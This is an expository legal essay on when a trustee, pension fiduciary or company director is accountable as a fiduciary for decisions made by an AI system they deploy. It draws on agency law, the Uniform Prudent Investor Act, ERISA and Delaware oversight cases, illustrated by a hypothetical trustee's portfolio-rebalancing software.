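# Defining a principal's fiduciary accountability for an AI deployment

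## What it means to answer as a fiduciary for an AI system

A fiduciary is someone who holds discretionary power over another party's interests and owes that party loyalty and care. Trustees, company directors and lawyers are familiar examples. Loyalty means using the power for the other party's benefit rather than one's own, and care means using it with the competence and diligence that people in the same position normally show. Fiduciary accountability is the obligation to explain and justify how one used entrusted power, and to bear consequences if the justification fails. It also covers power the fiduciary has delegated to an employee, another firm or a machine.

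*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes systems that plan and carry out long tasks while people do little more than set the goal. A fiduciary who runs such a system may learn of a decision only after it has taken effect. Trust law, company law, regulation, philosophy and computer science each offer part of the answer to when that person is accountable for the decision as a fiduciary, but no field has a settled definition of this accountability.

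Suppose Joan Pryce is the sole trustee of a $10 million trust that her late brother set up for his two young children. She lets an AI system rebalance the portfolio without asking her first. The system sells holdings that have grown past their target share of the fund and buys those that have fallen below it. Her only written limit is that no single trade may exceed $200,000 (2% of the fund).

Pryce is the accountable principal, the named person on whose behalf the AI system runs and who must answer for its decisions. The children are the beneficiaries, whose interests she must serve. A court with power over the trust is a forum, a body entitled to demand the account and impose consequences. A regulator or the beneficiaries themselves can also be a forum.

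### Which way the duty runs

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the words "agent" and "principal". Section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the leading summary of US agency law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship between two persons who both consent to it. Under this definition, the agent works for the principal and remains "subject to the principal's control". Section 8.01 places the duty of loyalty on the agent, and section 8.09 requires the agent to stay within the authority granted and follow lawful instructions.

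In agency law, the agent is the fiduciary and the principal is the one who benefits. Someone who tells an AI system to book her own holiday is therefore nobody's fiduciary. Even if the law treated the system as her agent, the system would owe loyalty to her, not the reverse. A person becomes a fiduciary through something other than being in charge of an AI system, such as a trust deed, a seat on a board or a client's mandate. Pryce has fiduciary accountability for the rebalancing because she owed the children loyalty and care before she installed any software.

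One firm can hold both positions. An investment manager is its client's agent, and if the manager runs an AI system to pick the client's shares, it is also the accountable principal for that system. A fiduciary does not have to be an agent in the strict sense, however. Kolt notes that the American Law Institute denies that "true agency" exists between a company's shareholders and its directors, although directors are fiduciaries. Pryce is in a similar position, since she does not take orders from the children.

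Computer scientists give the same words another meaning. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) compares the legal and technical meanings. Writers on accountability use the words in a third way.

| Field | "Agent" | "Principal" |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | The AI system | The programmer or user whose objective the system pursues |
| Agency law | A person who acts for another and owes that other loyalty | The person to whom the agent owes loyalty |
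| Accountability theory | The person or body that must give the account | The party that delegated the task |

The first row does not mention the children. Desai and Riedl find that the standard technical account of an agent omits loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to train systems with those duties in mind. That would help Pryce more than the children. A system perfectly loyal to its user could help a dishonest trustee steer trades towards a broker who pays her a commission. A trust requires loyalty to the beneficiary, who may never use the software.

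### Programs as instruments

Under the common law, an AI system cannot currently be a fiduciary itself. In a comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement, which Kolt quotes, the American Law Institute states that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". DeMott, who was in charge of drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that an agent has to be a person, someone able to hold rights and bear obligations, and that a program is in the same class as a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

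When an employee injures someone while on private business, the employer can often escape liability by showing that the employee was acting outside the job. DeMott concludes that a user has no equivalent defence for a program. If the program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, agency law treats the user as it would after the failure of any other instrument. Pryce therefore could not argue in court that the system had been acting outside its job.

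The rule determines only whose act the trade was. Whether Pryce was careless in making it that way is a separate question about her duty to the children.

Air Canada has tried the argument that DeMott rules out. Desai and Riedl recount how the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could have a discount, which the airline then refused. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit also treated an AI assistant as a tool in an August 2026 ruling. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an assistant that shops on Amazon through the user's browser. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the judges held that the assistant, "however advanced", is not a person under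 the federal computer-access statute. Neither case concerned a fiduciary, and the Ninth Circuit judges disclaimed any "new legal regime governing agentic AI" in a passage reproduced on Eric Goldman's blog in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). FindLaw (2026) reported that Amazon asked the full court on August 18 to rehear the case.

Scholars disagree about how long the instrument rule will last. Kolt notes that the comment to section 1.04 includes the words "at present", which leave room for a different rule as the technology changes, and that its drafters cited only one article in support. Some of the writers he lists think agency law already suits software with discretion, because human agents also interpret instructions and depart from them. Others reply that a relationship with a bot would be unrecognisable as agency. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes,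 raises the objection most relevant to accountability. A principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority, so agency law would be least useful where a system is most autonomous. Treating the software as an agent rather than an instrument could give its user a defence that is unavailable under the present rule.

The company that supplies an AI system may still be a real agent in the deployment. Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent* that in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US discrimination suit over software that screens job applicants, the employers' alleged agent is Workday, Inc., not its program. The court let that theory past a motion to dismiss in July 2024, which means only that the claim could proceed. If Pryce bought rebalancing as a managed service, the supplier might likewise be her agent and owe duties to her, but she would still owe her own duties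 to the children.

### Accountability requires someone who can ask

Fiduciary accountability consists of a duty and a relation to somebody who can demand an explanation. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) starts from a description of this relation published in 2007 by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In his account, an actor explains and justifies its conduct to a forum. The forum asks questions and passes judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

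Novelli and colleagues add three conditions without which no such relation can exist:

- *Authority recognition.* Those who delegate a task grant the actor authority to serve their interests, and the actor recognises that the forum will hold it to account. Without this, reporting is a favour that the actor can withdraw.
- *Interrogation.* The actor is open to scrutiny from outside. Someone who answers only to herself is not accountable at all.
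- *Limitation of power.* The forum can monitor and evaluate what the actor does, and this constrains arbitrary use of the power.

For simplicity, they assume that the forum is also the party that delegated the power, though they allow that the two can differ. They differ in Pryce's trust. Her brother, who granted the power, is dead, and the children are too young to question anyone, so the court may be the only forum that can question her. If nobody brings the matter to court, she still has a duty but very little accountability in practice.

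One example is a bank that uses an AI system to decide on loans. A customer can ask the bank to explain a credit assessment that rests on discriminatory data, and may get the decision revised. The bank is accountable for the AI system, but not as a fiduciary, because a lender does not ordinarily undertake to put a loan applicant's interests first.

Accountability in this sense is easily confused with causal and moral responsibility. Suppose a data supplier sends a wrong price and Pryce's system sells $200,000 of bonds too cheaply. The supplier is causally responsible because its error helped cause the loss, but it may have no obligation to explain itself to the children. Pryce may deserve no moral blame if she chose the system with care and had no way to detect the fault. Novelli and colleagues treat moral responsibility as something people can judge in themselves. They point out that people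 can be accountable for collective acts that were not their personal fault, and can also do wrong without being answerable to anyone in particular.

Liability is a legal consequence, such as an order to repay the trust. It can arise without fault, as in vicarious liability, where a relationship alone makes one person liable for another's wrong. Under section 7.07, for example, an employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their work. A court might decide that Pryce owes nothing for the cheap sale, but she would still have had to show what she authorised, what she checked and why she thought it prudent.

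The distinction is useful because many people contribute to what an AI system does. Novelli and colleagues compare the opaque failures of AI systems to the problem of "many hands", in which an outcome has so many contributors that nobody can identify the one responsible. A fiduciary duty avoids part of this problem because it attaches to Pryce before anything goes wrong, however many suppliers and developers turn out to have contributed to the loss.

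### Three conditions in plain words

For a named person to answer as a fiduciary for a decision of an AI system, three things seem necessary.

The authority condition is that the accountable principal had the right and the practical power to set, limit and stop what the system does. Agency law already has a developed idea of control. A comment to section 1.01, which Desai and Riedl quote, presupposes that the principal can assess the agent's performance, give instructions and end the arrangement throughout its life. A right counts even if the principal never uses it. Chang relies on this to argue that employers keep control over Workday's screening, since they can cancel the contract, switch off features, audit the results and override single decisions. That may be enough to make Workday an agent. But Pryce would not meet the authority condition if she could only cancel a contract on thirty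 days' notice, because she would have the right to stop the system without the power to stop this afternoon's trades. She would still answer for her decision to give up that power, under the legal test for delegation by trustees.

The information condition is that Pryce knew, or could and should have known, enough to use the power. Without "should", a trustee could escape accountability by never looking. Agency law has a similar standard in section 8.06, which requires an agent seeking consent to a conflict of interest to disclose what the agent knows, has reason to know or should know. Kolt expects AI systems to hold information that their users lack, and he doubts that ordinary monitoring can keep up with their speed and scale. If the system trades too fast for anyone to review a trade beforehand, Pryce could not have known about it in time, and the better question is whether she should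 have run the system at that speed.

The duty condition is that she owed a specified obligation to a specified beneficiary. This separates her from the bank, the airline and the holidaymaker, who may all have authority over a system and plenty of information about it.

These conditions have no agreed formal statement. They combine the control that agency law requires, the scrutiny that Bovens and Novelli et al. describe, and the duty that makes someone a fiduciary. "Practical power" and "enough" information are both matters of degree, with no accepted threshold. It is also unsettled whether the conditions had to hold at each trade or only when Pryce switched the system on.

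A computable definition, which a program can use to determine from stated records whether accountability holds, would have to settle such points. Its author would have to say which records count and where the thresholds lie, and two people who applied it to the same records would get the same answer. A program could also apply it before the system places its first trade. Novelli and colleagues call this kind of use proactive, as opposed to reactive use, which begins after something has gone wrong, when courts usually get involved.

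A program can check a trade against the $200,000 limit with a single comparison, and how much more it can evaluate depends on what the records contain. But ten sales of $200,000 in a day would each pass that check while together moving $2 million, a fifth of the fund. If a human agent had made those sales, a court deciding whether Pryce authorised them would ask under section 2.01 what the agent reasonably believed she wanted. There is no settled equivalent of that question for a program.

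## A trustee who delegates investment decisions to an AI system

Section 9 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model statute that US states can adopt, covers trustees who hand investment decisions to someone else. A court could use it to judge Pryce's choice to let software trade with a $200,000 limit and no other instructions. Colorado enacted section 9 in 1995 as *Delegation of investment and management functions*, in the Colorado Revised Statutes. Section 807 of the Uniform Trust Code, another model statute, applies the same test to the delegation of a trustee's duties and powers more broadly. *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, Palkowski's analysis for the Louisiana Law Review, cites a 2008 Supreme Court opinion in which the justices counted 44 states and the District of Columbia with versions of the Act.

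### Three duties and a release

A trustee may delegate an investment function only if a prudent trustee with comparable skills could properly do so in the circumstances. She must also use reasonable care, skill and caution in:

- selecting the agent
- deciding what the agent may do and on what conditions, in keeping with the trust deed and the aims of the trust
- periodically reviewing the agent's actions, to monitor its performance and its compliance with the terms.

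A trustee who does all this is not liable to the beneficiaries or the trust for the agent's decisions. The agent owes the trust a duty to take reasonable care to comply with the terms of the delegation. By accepting the work, it also submits to the courts of the state whose law governs the trust.

The terms are relevant to the authority condition because they set what the agent may do and how the trustee can stop it. Periodic review is relevant to the information condition, and the duty comes from the trust itself. The release removes Pryce's liability for the agent's mistakes, but she remains accountable because she would still have to show a court how she chose, instructed and checked the agent.

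Suppose Pryce had hired an investment firm instead of running the software herself, and the firm carelessly sold $2 million of bonds at 3% below their market price, costing the trust $60,000. If Pryce had met all three duties, the trust could recover only from the firm. The official comment to the Colorado Revised Statutes presents this as adequate protection, since the children can rely on Pryce to enforce the firm's obligations. Loring and Rounds (2025), in *A Trustee's Handbook*, complain that nobody has seriously explained why the beneficiary, rather than the trustee, now bears the loss. The trustee may be innocent, but the children had no part in her decision to delegate.

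States have both tightened and loosened the rule. The version published by the Kansas Legislature requires the agent to meet the same standards as the trustee and makes the agent directly liable to each beneficiary. The California Probate Code (2023) makes the trustee's release from liability subject to exceptions in another section. The West Virginia Code's *Delegation of investment and management functions* adds a release for a trustee who delegates to a fellow trustee.

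A trustee's liability also depends on the trust deed. Family Wealth Report, a trade publication, claims that South Dakota, Delaware, Tennessee and New Hampshire let the person who sets up a trust protect its trustees from virtually all liability. A program deciding whether Pryce was liable would therefore need the state and the deed before it assessed any trades.

### Why the law once forbade this

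Until the late twentieth century, the default rule barred trustees from delegating investment decisions. The American Law Institute's 1959 summary of trust law stated that trustees should not delegate anything they could reasonably be required to do themselves, and specifically that they could not delegate the power to select investments. In 1927, a Washington court had held that a trustee who delegated became a guarantor of any loss, even if the delegation had not caused it.

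In *Reversing the Nondelegation Rule of Trust-Investment Law*, Langbein (1994) looked for the purposes behind the old rule while he was the reporter for the committee drafting the new Act. One was to stop a trustee from handing over the whole trust and in effect resigning without the court's permission. Langbein accepts that purpose, and the modern law still forbids total delegation. Another was to respect a settlor (the person who sets up a trust) who had chosen a trustee for her personal qualities. He thinks this almost never applies to investing, where professionals are easy to replace. The rule was also supposed to stop trusts from paying twice, but trustees already had a duty to keep expenses reasonable.

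The old rule also distinguished "ministerial" tasks, which a trustee could delegate, from "discretionary" ones, which she could not. Langbein calls this a labelling game, because even menial tasks involve some discretion. In practice, trustees hired advisers and then went through the motions of deciding for themselves. If an investment went wrong, the parties argued about whether the trustee had exercised independent judgment. Langbein thinks it more useful to ask whether the trustee used due care in selecting, instructing and monitoring the adviser.

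His criticism also applies to a trustee who approves every trade that an AI system recommends. A log of 500 approvals and no refusals is poor evidence that the trustee judged any of the trades. Pryce at least did not pretend to judge them, since she let the system trade without asking her.

By the time Langbein wrote, special legislation had already reversed the rule against delegation for most charities and for pension plans, and lawyers routinely wrote private trusts to avoid it. The American Law Institute abandoned the rule in 1992 and stated that a trustee may sometimes have a duty to delegate. Langbein favored delegation because investing requires expertise, and he saw no more reason to expect an ordinary trustee to be able to manage a portfolio than to perform stomach surgery.

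### Whether software can be the agent

Palkowski relies heavily on the fact that the Act does not define "agent". He argues that courts applying section 9 look at how the trustee delegated rather than at who or what performed the work. His examples are a 2006 Ohio appeal, in which the court set out the three duties as a framework, and a 2005 Pennsylvania decision that released fiduciaries who fulfilled them. He reports finding no federal or state statute that categorically prohibits AI systems from serving as investment agents. He concludes that they can "likely function as permissible agents" if the trustee selects, limits and monitors them properly.

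The rest of section 9 is difficult to apply to an AI system. Under it, an agent owes the trust a duty and submits to a court's jurisdiction, but a program can do neither because in law it is only an instrument.

Palkowski does not explain how software would owe the agent's duty. A defender of his view could argue that the duty and the submission to the court follow only for agents capable of bearing them and don't define what an agent is, but the release would then leave the children with no claim against Pryce and no agent to sue. The official comment justifies the release partly on the ground that the agent is responsible to the trust, and its drafters thought it imprudent to leave beneficiaries without a remedy against wilful wrongdoing. A court that took the comment seriously would probably refuse to release a trustee whose only "agent" was a program.

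Palkowski makes a good case that Pryce may use the system, but he is less clear about whether using it releases her. He cites no decision in which a court accepted software as the agent, and he writes elsewhere in the article that AI is a delegated tool and that the trustee retains ultimate responsibility.

English law seems to reach a similar result. The Trustee Act 2000 allows trustees to appoint agents, including agents to manage assets, but Brown (2025) argues in *AI and trusteeship* that the law assumes a delegate is a legal person capable of holding responsibility. An AI system may act as the trustee's agent in fact, but it cannot legally hold or exercise her discretion. Brown would let it perform operational tasks, such as keeping records or calculating what each member of a large class of beneficiaries should receive. A trustee also could not satisfy her statutory duty to take investment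 advice by asking an AI system, because the adviser must hold a licence under UK financial services law.

Brown also argues that trusteeship requires human judgment, but this is weaker than his argument from legal personality, which would hold however capable the software became. One of his examples is a 1987 case about a company that owned a hotel in Torquay. An heir entitled to 46/80 of the trust's shares asked for the shares themselves. The court refused because a controlling stake carries a premium, so he would have received more than 46/80 of the value. Brown considers such decisions beyond AI's current capabilities, but he cites no test of any AI system, and recognizing that a controlling stake carries a premium hardly seems to require a human.

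His distinction between operational and discretionary tasks also resembles the one that American lawyers gave up. Rebalancing involves both kinds of task, and the same program does both within seconds. If Pryce sets a target of 60% shares and 40% bonds, calculating how much to sell is arithmetic, but choosing which bonds to sell, when and at what price involves discretion.

Other writers would give AI a larger role:

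- Reyes (2024), in *Trust Law and AI*, argues that AI should be able to act as an acceptable trustee of an express trust, meaning one that somebody deliberately sets up. According to Brown, Reyes proposes human "protectors" to assist the AI and contractual remedies for programming errors. Brown replies that neither would give AI legal personality or relieve human trustees of their obligations.
- Murphy (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever*, accepts that software cannot currently be a trustee in most US states, because nobody can sue it or hold it liable. His workaround is to appoint a limited liability company as trustee. A human would manage the company under an agreement that could require her to follow the AI's directions.
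- Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, reports a proposal by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin to treat AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". Courts would apply objective standards in place of a state of mind, including fiduciary standards where AI does fiduciary work.

Murphy's proposal at least gives the children someone to sue, although a company with no assets would be of little use to them. He describes the human manager as a safeguard against the AI's errors, but it is hard to see how she could be one if her contract obliges her to follow the AI's directions. She would lack the power to stop it, which the authority condition requires. The Ayres and Balkin proposal would help a court decide whether a sale was careless without asking what the software intended, but someone would still have to pay for any loss.

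### The vendor in the agent's place

The company behind the system is a legal person, so it could be the agent under section 9, depending on what it agreed to do. If it agreed to invest the trust's money and uses AI to do so, it is the agent, and the release can apply in the ordinary way. If it only licenses software that Pryce installs and configures, it has probably not accepted any trust function. Loring and Rounds draw a related distinction between an agent with investment discretion, who is a fiduciary, and one who only holds the assets and keeps the accounts.

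Tracz (2026), in *AI and the Prudent Investor Rule*, starts with the first arrangement, in which the trustee's agent uses AI as a tool. He argues that a trustee cannot exercise reasonable care without knowing how her agent uses AI, because markets change over time and financial data are limited and contain far more noise than signal. She would have to consider that use when selecting the firm, setting the terms and conducting each review. On this view, a trustee who hires a reputable firm but never asks about its software could lose the release.

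A trustee can also lose the release because of the contract's terms. Under the comment, no trustee could prudently accept an investment management agreement that leaves the trust without recourse against reckless mismanagement. If an AI vendor's standard terms excluded liability for recklessness, Pryce would fail the second duty by signing them, even if the system then performed well. A cap on damages is a harder case because the comment does not address whether a prudent trustee could accept one for ordinary carelessness. If the vendor charged $5,000 a year and limited its liability to one year's fees, the trust could recover at most $5,000 of a $60,000 loss caused by such carelessness.

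According to the comment, if Pryce's usual fee covers managing the investments, she should ordinarily lower it when she pays an outside manager to do so. The same reasoning would seem to apply if the trust pays for software that does her work.

### Applying the rule to Pryce

A prudent family trustee could delegate a function like rebalancing. The trustee could not delegate decisions about how much to pay each child, according to a practitioner's guide that Palkowski cites, and handing over the entire trust would breach even the modern rule.

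For the selection step, Pryce would need to show what she learned about the system before switching it on. Palkowski suggests looking at its past performance, data sources, risk controls and conflicts of interest, as well as the vendor's expertise. He concedes that an opaque system makes it harder to prove that the choice was prudent. The Kansas statute (Kansas Legislature, 2019) is more specific. It requires an inquiry into the agent's experience, performance history, professional licensing and errors and omissions insurance, though a program, unlike a firm, has no licence or insurance policy to show.

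Pryce probably fails at the second step. Palkowski thinks a trustee should specify which functions the system may perform and which types of asset it may use, along with diversification, risk, liquidity and performance benchmarks. Palkowski also thinks the trustee should keep material decisions for herself. Pryce has specified only a limit on the size of each sale. At ten sales a day within that limit, the system could sell holdings worth the whole fund in five trading days. If her contract also required thirty days' notice to cancel, that would count against her at this step, because the American Law Institute lists the duration and conditions of a delegation among its significant terms.

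The third step requires "periodic" review, but section 9 does not set an interval. A quarterly review might be enough for a manager who trades twice a year but would be of little use for a system that can turn over the fund in a week. Palkowski would also have trustees review updates and changes to the model. If the vendor replaces the model in March, Pryce's care in choosing the January version is not much evidence about the new one.

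A program could check some of this, as the table shows, but only the parts that leave a record.

| Step | A program could check | A court would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Whether the agent is a legal person with a current licence and insurance | Whether the trustee's inquiries were careful enough |
| Scope and terms | Whether written limits exist and whether each trade is within them | Whether the limits suit the purposes of the trust |
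| Periodic review | The date of the last review and of the last model update | Whether the trustee understood what she reviewed and responded sensibly |

If Pryce failed the second step, she would lose the release even if she had hired a firm, but she would not automatically be liable for the $60,000. In his draft of the Act, Langbein judged a trustee by her conduct in the circumstances at the time, not by the outcome, and he insisted that trustees are not insurers.

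The harder case is a trustee who carefully tests, sets limits on and reviews software she runs herself, which then makes a sale that no prudent investor would have made. She probably has no agent and therefore no release, but her precautions are still good evidence that she acted prudently. If a firm had made the sale, the carelessness would be the firm's, but a sale by her own software is legally her act. A court would have to choose between judging the sale itself and judging her decision to rely on the system. That choice could determine who bears the whole loss, and neither Palkowski nor Brown cites a case that settles it.

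### The named fiduciary in pension law

Pryce's trust has only one trustee, so it is clear who is accountable. A pension plan may involve an employer, a committee, several trustees and dozens of investment firms. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the US federal law on pension and benefit plans, addresses this in section 402 by requiring every plan to have a written instrument that provides for one or more "named fiduciaries" with authority to control and manage the plan.

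According to the US Department of Labor, a plan names a fiduciary so that employees and others can find out who is responsible for operating it. A corporation can be the named fiduciary, but the department advises that the plan should then have the corporation designate specified individuals or other persons to carry out the work.

Under section 405 of ERISA, a plan may set out a procedure for a named fiduciary to allocate much of this work to other people. The named fiduciary is then not liable for what they do unless she breached her own duties by making the allocation, by the way she set up or carried out the procedure, or by letting the allocation continue. She also remains liable if, for example, she knowingly helps to conceal someone else's breach. Liability for letting an allocation continue serves much the same purpose as periodic review under section 9, because a choice that was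 prudent when made may become indefensible within months.

This procedure does not cover managing the plan's assets. The trustees hold that power unless the plan makes them subject to a named fiduciary's directions or a named fiduciary appoints an investment manager. After such an appointment, the trustees are not liable for the manager's acts and need not invest the assets it controls, but they remain liable for their own acts. The Department of Labor also treats company directors who select a plan's fiduciaries as fiduciaries themselves, with responsibility largely limited to selecting and retaining those fiduciaries.

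An AI system almost certainly cannot hold any of these positions. The department describes a fiduciary as a "person", a term that includes corporations, and section 405 also refers to allocating responsibilities to a "person". But a company that runs an AI system could be the investment manager. Langbein notes that ERISA imposes fiduciary liability on everyone who exercises discretion over plan assets, so a company that makes the investment decisions could not avoid the duty by calling its product a tool.

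ERISA is therefore stricter than section 9 about identifying the accountable principal, and a program could easily check whether a plan names one. The name is weaker evidence that the principal meets the authority and information conditions. A plan could name a benefits director who has full authority on paper but cannot interrupt the trading system or access its records. Section 402 requires the plan to describe any procedure for allocating responsibilities for the plan's operation, but not to list the decisions that software makes.

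## Company directors and the duty to be informed

With enough patience, Pryce could review every trade her system makes for the trust. The directors of a large company can't review every decision, because most decisions never reach them. Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, therefore requires directors to make an effort to obtain information about serious problems. A director who never arranged for such problems to be reported to her has a poor excuse if she says that nobody told her about one.

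Suppose Pryce also sits on the board of a pharmacy chain. An AI system reads 50,000 prescriptions a day and selects the ones a pharmacist must review for dangerous drug combinations. In March the vendor updates the system, and as far as the pharmacists can tell, the number of dangerous combinations it misses rises from 3 a month to 40.

Pryce owes her duties as a director to the company and its shareholders. A patient who takes a dangerous combination might sue the company, but Pryce is not the patient's fiduciary. Her fiduciary accountability concerns what the errors cost the company, and it depends on what she did to find out about them and how she responded.

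### The origin of the duty

In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court heard a case against directors who had not known that their employees were breaking antitrust law. It held that directors with no reason to suspect wrongdoing need not operate a "corporate system of espionage" to find it.

Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, declined to read that ruling as permission to remain uninformed. Allen headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company law disputes. Caremark, a health care company with about 7,000 employees, had paid around $250 million after the government investigated whether it was paying doctors to refer patients. Its shareholders brought a derivative suit, meaning that they sued on the company's behalf and any damages would go to the company.

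Allen concluded that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has an information and reporting system they judge adequate. The system should give senior managers and the board timely, accurate information about legal compliance and business performance. He left the system's level of detail to the directors and accepted that no system will catch every problem. He took *Graham* to mean only that directors may assume employees are honest unless they have grounds to suspect deception.

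Allen did not find that Caremark's directors had breached this duty. He approved a settlement, partly because he considered the claims against them extremely weak. Caremark had an internal audit plan and a written guide to contracts with doctors, and lawyers had advised the board that the company's practices were lawful.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). As Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, recounts, a bank had paid $50 million in fines because its employees failed to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, a law against money laundering. The court nevertheless upheld the dismissal of the suit, since the board had put considerable resources into compliance. It described two ways in which directors can breach the duty:

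- They completely fail to implement any reporting or information system or controls.
- They implement a system but consciously fail to monitor it, which prevents them from learning about risks that need their attention.

Allen had discussed oversight as part of the duty of care, but since *Stone* the courts have treated a failure of this kind as a breach of loyalty. The difference can determine whether directors owe damages, because Delaware lets a company's charter excuse them from paying for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

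### Reports that never reached the board

*Marchand* concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream manufacturer. In early 2015, listeria in its products killed three people. The company recalled everything it made, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. A shareholder sued the directors over the resulting losses.

According to the complaint, management had known of a growing problem for two years. Ten tests came back positive for listeria in 2014 alone, but that year's board minutes contain no mention of it. The directors did hear that an outside sanitation audit "went well". When they first discussed the outbreak, after a limited recall in February 2015, they left the response to management.

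A lower court had dismissed the claim because it thought the shareholder was complaining that Blue Bell's controls were ineffective, not that it had none. The company had safety manuals for employees, commissioned audits and received regular visits from government inspectors. The Delaware Supreme Court, in an opinion by Strine, reversed the decision because all of this happened below board level. The complaint supported an inference that the directors had no committee for food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers did talk to the board about "operational issues", but Strine pointed out that this probably happens at every board meeting of every company. For a company that made almost nothing but ice cream, food safety was "mission critical", and the board had to make its own effort to monitor it.

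The pharmacy chain could be in a similar position. It might have technical documentation from the vendor, a log of every prescription and a team that tests the system weekly. None of that would show that the board had arranged to hear about patient safety.

The court was deciding only whether the suit could continue, so it took the shareholder's allegations as true and did not find that anyone had breached a duty. The suit got this far because the shareholder had first obtained the company's books and records, which showed what the board had and had not discussed.

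### Officers who see the warnings first

At Blue Bell, the warnings reached managers but not the board. In January 2023, *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) held that a company's officers, the senior managers who run it from day to day, also have a duty of oversight. The law firm Goodwin (2023) describes this as the first Delaware decision to hold so expressly.

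The defendant was David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's from 2015 to 2019. Shareholders alleged that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. The signs included two rounds of coordinated complaints to the federal employment regulator, each followed by a strike in several cities.

Under Laster's ruling, officers must make a good faith effort to set up systems that give them the information they need and can pass on to the board. They must also identify "red flags" and either deal with them or report them upward. A red flag is information that is material to the officer's duties, or that a senior officer or the board would want to have. An officer is generally responsible only for her own area, but she cannot ignore credible evidence that the company is breaking the law just because the problem belongs to another department.

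Two departments can easily each think the other is responsible for an AI system. The pharmacy chain's chief technology officer might regard the missed combinations as a clinical matter, while its chief pharmacist regards them as a software fault. Neither could ignore the errors if they were clearly illegal. But a rise from 3 to 40 might be dangerous without being clearly illegal, and whether either officer could ignore it would then depend largely on whose area it was. The board could avoid the problem by making one officer responsible for the system before it goes live.

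The ruling has not been tested much. The shareholders had not asked the McDonald's board to sue Fairhurst, and a derivative claim can proceed without that request only if they show that it would have been futile. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* ended the case against him because they had not shown this, so it was never decided whether he had breached the duty. The court also dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the reports they received. In a passage quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors*, the court explained that directors must "make a good faith effort".

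### What the bad faith test leaves unpunished

Directors and officers are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith. Allen required a "sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight", which he admitted was a high threshold. For a claim based on red flags, Laster required facts suggesting that the defendant knew of evidence of misconduct and consciously failed to act, and that this failure was serious enough to amount to bad faith. Gross negligence is not enough, even though in Delaware company law it means something close to recklessness.

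Shareholders have borne some very large losses under the test. Strine lists dismissed suits over the billions of dollars Citigroup lost on subprime mortgages and over deaths in General Motors cars. Both companies had systems for reporting risks to the board, and the plaintiffs could argue only that the systems should have been better.

Suppose that 40 missed combinations in March cost the pharmacy chain $5 million in settlements. Pryce's position would depend on why the board had not acted:

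| What the board had arranged | Likely result for the directors |
|---|---|
| No report on patient safety ever went to the board | The suit could probably proceed, as in *Marchand* |
| A quarterly report gave the average error rate for the year, which hid the rise in March | The suit would probably fail, because a system existed |
| The April report showed the rise, and the directors knowingly did nothing for months | The suit could proceed if the inaction was serious enough to suggest bad faith |

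The middle case is the most troubling for AI. A model can fail badly on a small group of cases while its average performance stays high, so a board could receive a report every quarter and learn nothing useful. A trustee who reviewed her agent that carelessly could lose the release from liability that the Uniform Prudent Investor Act gives her, but Pryce, as a director, would probably not be liable.

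Allen defends the high threshold on the grounds that qualified people would otherwise refuse to serve on boards, and that even a demanding test encourages directors to do their job in good faith. This is a reasonable argument about who should pay. But courts punish only the worst failures to meet the duty to be reasonably informed, so a finding of no liability is weak evidence that the directors knew enough.

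### Relying on experts and on software

Because directors cannot check everything they are told, Section 141(e) of the Delaware General Corporation Law protects those who rely in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. The same protection applies when directors rely on anyone else, if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company selected the person with reasonable care.

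In *Caremark*, experts had told the board that the company's practices were open to challenge but lawful, and Allen saw no evidence that the board's reliance on them was unreasonable. Laster applied section 141(e) to a board's reliance on its officers. The board could have relied in good faith on an officer who was overseeing his area badly if it had no reason to know.

An AI system is not an officer or an employee, and since the law treats a program as an instrument, it is hard to see how it could qualify as an "other person" with professional competence. The reasons for the protection don't apply well to an AI system either. Directors may assume that employees are honest, but a system's honesty does little to protect against an error that nobody has noticed. An officer, unlike a program, also has a duty to tell the board what it needs to know and can be sued for concealing it.

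A director could try to get around this in two ways. The first is to argue that the system's output is one of the company's records. That may work for a log of what the system did, but it is less convincing for a prediction or a recommendation, since a company could then turn any guess into a protected record by saving it. The second way is better: an officer examines the output and presents it to the board as the officer's own report, so the directors are relying on a person. But if they knew that the officer forwarded whatever the system produced without reading it, they would struggle to claim they had relied on the officer in good faith.

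### Whether courts should defer to directors who use AI

Courts are even more lenient about decisions a board actually makes. Under the business judgment rule, a judge does not ask whether a decision was wise, as long as the directors had no conflict of interest and reached it through a rational process or in a good faith effort to serve the company. Allen thought the rule should protect even a decision the judge considers "stupid" or "egregious".

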